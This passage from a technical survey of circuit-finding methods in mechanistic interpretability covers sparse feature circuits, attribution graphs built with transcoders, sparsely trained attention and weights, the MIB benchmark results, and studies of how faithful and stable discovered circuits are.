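Marks and colleagues avoid both sweeps by using gradients. They insert the autoencoder's equation into the model's computation, which leaves the output unchanged because the error term restores whatever the features miss. The features and errors then become nodes. If g is the gradient with respect to the activation x, the gradient with respect to fᵢ is g · vᵢ, and the noising estimates are

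effect of feature i ≈ (fᵢ(clean) − fᵢ(corrupted)) × (g · vᵢ)

effect of the error ≈ (ε(clean) − ε(corrupted)) · g

These estimates add up to the attribution patching estimate for the whole activation, so the method divides a component's score among its features and the part of the activation they don't explain. Compared with exact patching, the estimates were generally good but too small for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps. They blend the activations at each location in the model separately, so the number of passes grows with the model's depth but not with the number of features.

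The method keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold and scores only the edges between them. The estimated effect of an edge from u to d is the product of the change in u, the gradient of d with respect to u with all other nodes between them held constant, and the gradient of the metric with respect to d. One backward pass from d gives the gradient of d with respect to every feature at an upstream location, so the number of passes depends on how many downstream nodes were kept.

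If d is an error term, it has 512 entries in Pythia 70M, and a separate backward pass for each would be slow. Taking the dot product of the error with the metric's gradient first, while treating that gradient as a constant, leaves only one number to differentiate. This requires two backward passes instead of 512.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next word should be "have" rather than "has". The corrupted prompt changed "girls" to "girl". To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset, then scaled the result so that 0 is the score with all nodes averaged and 1 is the full model's score. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia 70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000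 in Gemma.

The comparison somewhat favors features over neurons, because an error term counts as one node but contains a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's errors, the model's performance fell severely, though removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Including errors can also reward a worse autoencoder, which leaves more information in the error terms and so can produce a smaller circuit with the same faithfulness. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because its features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different ones.

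The circuits they read feature by feature were much less faithful. They kept these circuits small enough to inspect, with 86 nodes for Pythia 70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the beginning and end of the clause "that the teacher sees", and later ones promote the matching verb form. This may correctly describe one route to the answer, but it leaves out about four fifths of the behaviour.

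The profession classifier gives better evidence that the features are useful. Marks and colleagues trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by learning gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. They found a circuit of 67 features in Pythia 70M, read examples of what activated them, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and retraining the final layer on the original biased data raised it to 93.1%. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Removing 55 neurons, chosen with the help of the balanced labels, raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

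### Fewer dictionaries for a larger model

An 80-layer model with three autoencoders per layer would need 240 autoencoders. An extension to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model used only four, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Researchers selected features by training a mask over them instead of scoring each one separately and applying a threshold, and they left out the error terms. One circuit of fewer than 20 features kept 95% of the model's performance on its task.

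One task was to predict the output of a Python program that looks up a name in a dictionary. The circuit suggested that the model detects whether the name is present by checking whether its token has occurred before. The researchers wrote a prompt in which a name missing from the dictionary also appeared elsewhere in the program, and the model failed to predict the error message. This result supports the proposed mechanism without relying on the circuit's faithfulness score.

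The sparse placement of the autoencoders makes it harder to find where a step in the computation happens. On IOI, a name that the model uses only at the end must pass through every autoencoder, so the circuit includes a feature for it in each one, even if nothing in between uses it. The researchers described their results as interim and had not yet scored edges.

### Attribution graphs

When an MLP layer lies between two features, a gradient describes its response only near one activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, avoids this by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. An autoencoder reproduces an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input:

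zᵢ = activation function(eᵢ · MLP input + constant)

MLP output ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

The direction eᵢ determines when feature i is active, and dᵢ is the direction it writes. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. A feature that matters across several layers therefore needs to appear only once.

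They next freeze the attention weights and the scales of layer normalisation at their values from the original run. A head with fixed attention weights computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and dividing by a fixed scale is also linear. The route from one feature's output to another's input therefore contains no nonlinear steps apart from other features, which have nodes of their own. In the notation of Draye and colleagues, J is the matrix that describes everything between the two features when all nonlinear steps are frozen. The contribution of source s to the input of target t is then

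direct effect = zₛ × (dₛ · J · eₜ)

A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to. The contributions from all features, errors and input tokens, plus constants, add up exactly to the target's input. Suppose two sources have activations 2 and 1, with weights 1.5 and −0.5, and an error contributes 0.3. The target's input is then 3 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8. Removing the first source lowers this input to −0.2, which switches the target off if it is active only above a threshold of 1. The input falls by 3, the edge's value, but the target's activation falls by only 2.8, from 2.8 to 0. Because the threshold is nonlinear, multiplying edges along a path can give the wrong total effect.

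### What an attribution graph costs

A backward pass from one target computes J · eₜ at all earlier layers and positions. The dot product of this result with what each active source writes gives the edge from that source to the target. A full graph needs one backward pass per target, so a prompt with 5,000 active features takes about 5,000 passes. Starting at the logits and following only influential features reduces this number. The method needs no corrupted prompt, but without that comparison the graph includes features that reflect the prompt's grammar or topic as well as those specific to the behaviour.

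Training the transcoders takes far more compute. If the stream has d dimensions, the model has L layers and the dictionary has e features per dimension, Barez and colleagues give the number of transcoder parameters as

½ × e × d² × (L² + 3L)

With e = 32, the transcoders for GPT-2 small have 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the model itself. For a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream, they have about 300 billion. Barez and colleagues report 3,844 GPU-hours for training the transcoders of Gemma-2-9B, which is about $7,700 at the earlier price of $2 per hour. Researchers train the transcoders once for each model and can then use them on any prompt. Anthropic announced an open-source library for this purpose, developed by two Anthropic fellows, and Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

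### What freezing and replacement leave out

Freezing attention keeps each head's attention pattern but leaves out how the model computed it. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend. With attention frozen, upstream components can't change those patterns, so an attribution graph would show features for "Mary" contributing to the answer but omit the S-inhibition heads' influence on the choice between the names. The graph also combines all the heads that carry information between two features into one edge, and separating their contributions takes further computation.

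Barez and colleagues report that, without correction, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on only about 50% of prompts from a large text collection. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add extra nodes that supply the reconstruction error, the missing part of every MLP output, as a constant. With attention and normalisation frozen, the corrected model reproduces the original's activations exactly.

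This agreement holds for any transcoder, however bad, because the correction makes up the difference, so it is not evidence that the features describe the model's mechanism. The constants also have no incoming edges, so if a large contribution comes from an error node, researchers can't trace it any further back. When they change a feature, the constants stay the same, although in the original model the missing part might have changed too.

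Patching the original model provides an independent check on the graph. The library *circuit-tracer* lets a researcher set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. To switch off a feature, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the original MLP outputs and runs the rest of the model with its own MLP layers. If attention and normalisation are allowed to change, the run also includes the effects that the graph froze. The researcher can then compare the changes in later features and logits with the graph's predictions. Each intervention takes one forward pass, so checking a few important groups of features is easy. A mismatch means that the graph is missing something, but the researcher can't tell from it alone whether attention, normalisation or reconstruction error is responsible.

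### Training attention to use fewer connections

Instead of looking for small circuits in an ordinary model, researchers can train a model to have them. Draye and colleagues start with a trained model and add a gate to every connection in every attention head. At position i, the head's output becomes

sum over earlier and current positions j of Aᵢⱼ × attention weightᵢⱼ × valueⱼ

The gate Aᵢⱼ is 1 (open) with probability sigmoid(queryᵢ · keyⱼ) and 0 (closed) otherwise. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas ordinary softmax always leaves at least a small weight. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. The software adjusts the sparsity penalty automatically, increasing it whenever the loss is below the target.

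| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, reached to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A loss increase of 0.02 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 lowers it by about 4%. The sparse OLMo model largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. Training used sequences of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so tasks that need a much longer context could suffer more.

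To compare circuits, they patched each head exactly, ranked the heads by their effects, then kept the top heads and replaced the rest with zeros or averages. On a task that repeats a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to account for 90% of the logit difference, while the original needed 61. Each of these heads in the sparse model attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as induction heads should on repeated text. Across all the tasks they plotted, including IOI and greater-than, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

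The figure of 61 is probably not the size of the smallest circuit in the original model, because the ranking does not account for interactions between heads. The comparison still shows that the sparse model is easier to analyse with a simple sweep.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. To find how much of an edge passes through a head, Draye and colleagues also freeze that head and subtract the remaining effect from the original one. They can skip connections with closed gates because these must contribute zero, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

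They also examined what determined where those five heads attended. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed words, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". This analysis recovers some of what freezing attention leaves out. But the extra training changes the model, so the circuits found are those of the sparse version and may not match the original's.

### Training with fewer weights

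OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) restrict the weights instead of the attention connections. As Barez and colleagues describe it, training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every update, sets the rest to zero, and gradually reduces how many it keeps. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, so each neuron receives input from far fewer others. The circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. Replacing components with their averages confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

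This sparsity reduces performance more than Draye and colleagues found for sparse attention. For a model of a given size, more zeros make the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights improves the trade-off, so a larger sparse model can match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits. Training a sparse model takes substantially more compute than training an ordinary one. The researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million in GPT-2 small.

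## How circuits found by cheaper methods are tested

Researchers have tested the methods that use less compute in three ways. They compare a method's estimates with the exact effects of patching single components, check how much of a known circuit the method recovers, or patch everything outside the circuit it finds and measure that circuit's faithfulness. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

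In an OR circuit, either of two components is enough to produce the output. A method that estimates the noising effects exactly scores both components at zero and leaves both out, so its circuit has zero faithfulness. ACDC keeps one of the two, so its circuit fully preserves the output but recovers only half of the known circuit. A method that scored both components at 1 would find the whole circuit, even though its estimates of their effects would be wrong.

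Kramár and colleagues compared their estimates with exact effects, Syed and colleagues tested theirs against known circuits, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov emphasised faithfulness. Because these tests differ, the results are hard to compare.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same terms. One of its two tracks is about finding circuits. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a harder set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, because the choice of partner largely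 defines the task.

Each method ranks the edges or nodes, and the benchmark software builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. With k for the share of edges in the circuit, the two measures are

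circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f from k = 0 to k = 1

circuit–model distance (CMD) = area between f and 1 over the same range

A high CPR means that a method finds components that help the model give the right answer. A CMD near zero means that the method's circuits behave like the full model, which requires also including components that make the right answer less likely. If f is 1.5 at half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 at the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

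Both measures give small circuits very little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of k, so a method that recovers nothing at those sizes adds about 0.01 to its CMD. Yet many published circuits are that small, such as ACDC's greater-than circuit, which has about 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges.

These are some results from Mueller and colleagues. The AUROC, the AUC measure from earlier sections, measures how well a method recovers the edges of a circuit built into a separate model, and higher is better. The other columns show CMD, where lower is better.

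| Method | AUROC, known circuit | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Harder ARC set, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
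| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average scores on both CPR and CMD. Blending activations or learning masks gave competitive CMD scores but took more time or memory. Node circuits scored poorly, probably because the benchmark counts each node as all of its outgoing edges.

Exact edge patching gives the exact effect of each single edge by definition, and it had one of the best scores on IOI in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5 it did much worse than the gradient methods. Its AUROC there was below chance, meaning it ranked edges outside the known circuit above edges inside it more often than not. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. They suggest that interactions between edges may also contribute.

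EAP with mean values recovered the known circuit better than EAP-IG with blended inputs, but had a worse CMD in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model. This is partly because the faithfulness test uses activations from matched prompts, which favours methods that also use them.

The 2025 shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the same benchmark. Arad and colleagues report eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask, which gave the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 (2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs). Another team recalculated edge scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign was inconsistent. This method's CMD was 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

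Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure. The averaging team entered only three of the 11 combinations, no submission has a score for recovering the known circuit, and nobody compared running times. Many of the leading CMD scores differ by only 0.01, and that difference could come entirely from very small circuits.

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task, and researchers also use the benchmark in their own papers. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG and tests the modified methods on the Llama 3.1 tasks.

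### Models with a built-in circuit

For the AUROC test, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. As with models compiled by Tracr, the reference circuit comes from the model's design and doesn't depend on a researcher's cut-off. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit's components.

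Compiled models largely lack interaction, which is one of the main difficulties in trained models. Of the 129 Tracr programs discussed earlier, which come from the InterpBench collection, 99 have essentially none. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that in the other 30, interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method can therefore do well on these programs even if, in a trained model, it would miss the S-inhibition heads under denoising or rank a name mover as harmful under noising.

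These figures come from compiled programs, so they don't measure interaction in networks trained to follow a circuit, such as the benchmark's IOI model.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths
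- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to patch
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. Even tests with the same apparent aim can differ. If researchers run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components, the clean signal from those components can also travel along edges outside the circuit. If they run the clean prompt and corrupt all the edges outside the circuit, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. After testing several published circuits, including the one for IOI, Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

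Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much one of these choices matters. They used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control group. They extracted 75 circuits, one per model for each of three independent samples in each of these five conditions.

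They then tested the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions. When they kept only these edges clean, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing edge of the same components clean, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model, this change alone raised accuracy by 0.85. A circuit can therefore seem nearly complete because the test keeps edges that the search removed.

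The same experiments suggest that a method can have a good average on the benchmark and still find poor small circuits. With as many edges as ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover at least half of the accuracy. This doesn't contradict the benchmark's ranking, because the task and the measure are different, but a researcher who wants a small circuit should test circuits of that size.

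### Circuits that change from run to run

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much circuits change with the data and the settings. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds variation.

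They then repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. When they paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling, the average was 0.799.

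Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each result with the most typical of the seven circuits. On IOI, the overlap was as low as 0.071. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they mainly show that the search failed. The greater-than results are more informative because six of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the model on only about 20% of prompts. Their overlap with the typical circuit still ranged from 0.086 to 1.

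Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between structure and performance. In their largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. Yet the circuits were about as accurate on each other's data as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. To test this, the researchers added the edges found for only one band to the edges shared by all conditions. The resulting accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. They conclude that the circuits for different bands perform the same computation.

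### Searching for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task. They trained a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small and set every edge outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they trained another mask with a penalty for including the same edges.

On IOI, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common. Chen and colleagues argue that a model has so many possible subgraphs that many small ones will produce nearly the same output. They prove that such circuits exist if the model is approximately linear near the given inputs.

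These circuits meet a weaker standard than reproducing the model's output. The accuracy test checks only which of the two names scores higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a circuit can pass even if its logit difference is far from the model's. Setting the other edges to zero also puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

The smallest circuit found has only three edges and reaches 86.7% accuracy. The input feeds MLP layer 0, which feeds the values of head 10.7, which writes to the logits. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it works against the right answer. With nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than the score of "Mary". If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, which the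 head does not do in the intact model.

### Noisy methods or several sufficient circuits

These results may mean that the searches are too noisy to find the right circuit, or that several circuits are sufficient.

There is good evidence that noise contributes to the instability of these circuits. Exact effects vary from prompt to prompt, gradient estimates vary more, and a cut-off turns small differences in scores into different circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues combined three runs by keeping the edges that most of them had selected, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. But noise alone can't explain why circuits with different edges work equally well on new data, or why Chen and colleagues could find a second working circuit by penalising overlap with the first. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with the existence of several valid circuits but doesn't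 prove it.

How much the sufficient circuits differ depends partly on the test, and more demanding tests rule out some of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC while varying the order in which it visited the heads of each layer. With replacement values from matched prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, 174 of which appeared in every run. With zeros as the replacement values, they averaged 2,195 edges, only 302 of which appeared in every run. For masks learned with matched prompts, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.34 when training required the circuits to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, and 0.064 when it required only the right answer.

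Most plausibly, several sets of edges are sufficient, and noise helps determine which one a search returns. These sets need not be separate mechanisms, since backup heads and other redundant components could all contribute to one computation in the intact model, with many subsets of them large enough to sustain the behaviour. Results from the copying task suggest variations on one mechanism. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits.

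Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resamples and checking that the average Jaccard index is above 0.8, a threshold they call tentative, before treating a circuit as stable. A circuit with a low index can still be useful if it passes a strict faithfulness test, but an edge missing from it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that connection. A low index also makes recovering a hand-found circuit a less reliable test, because a method can score lower for returning a different circuit that works just as well.
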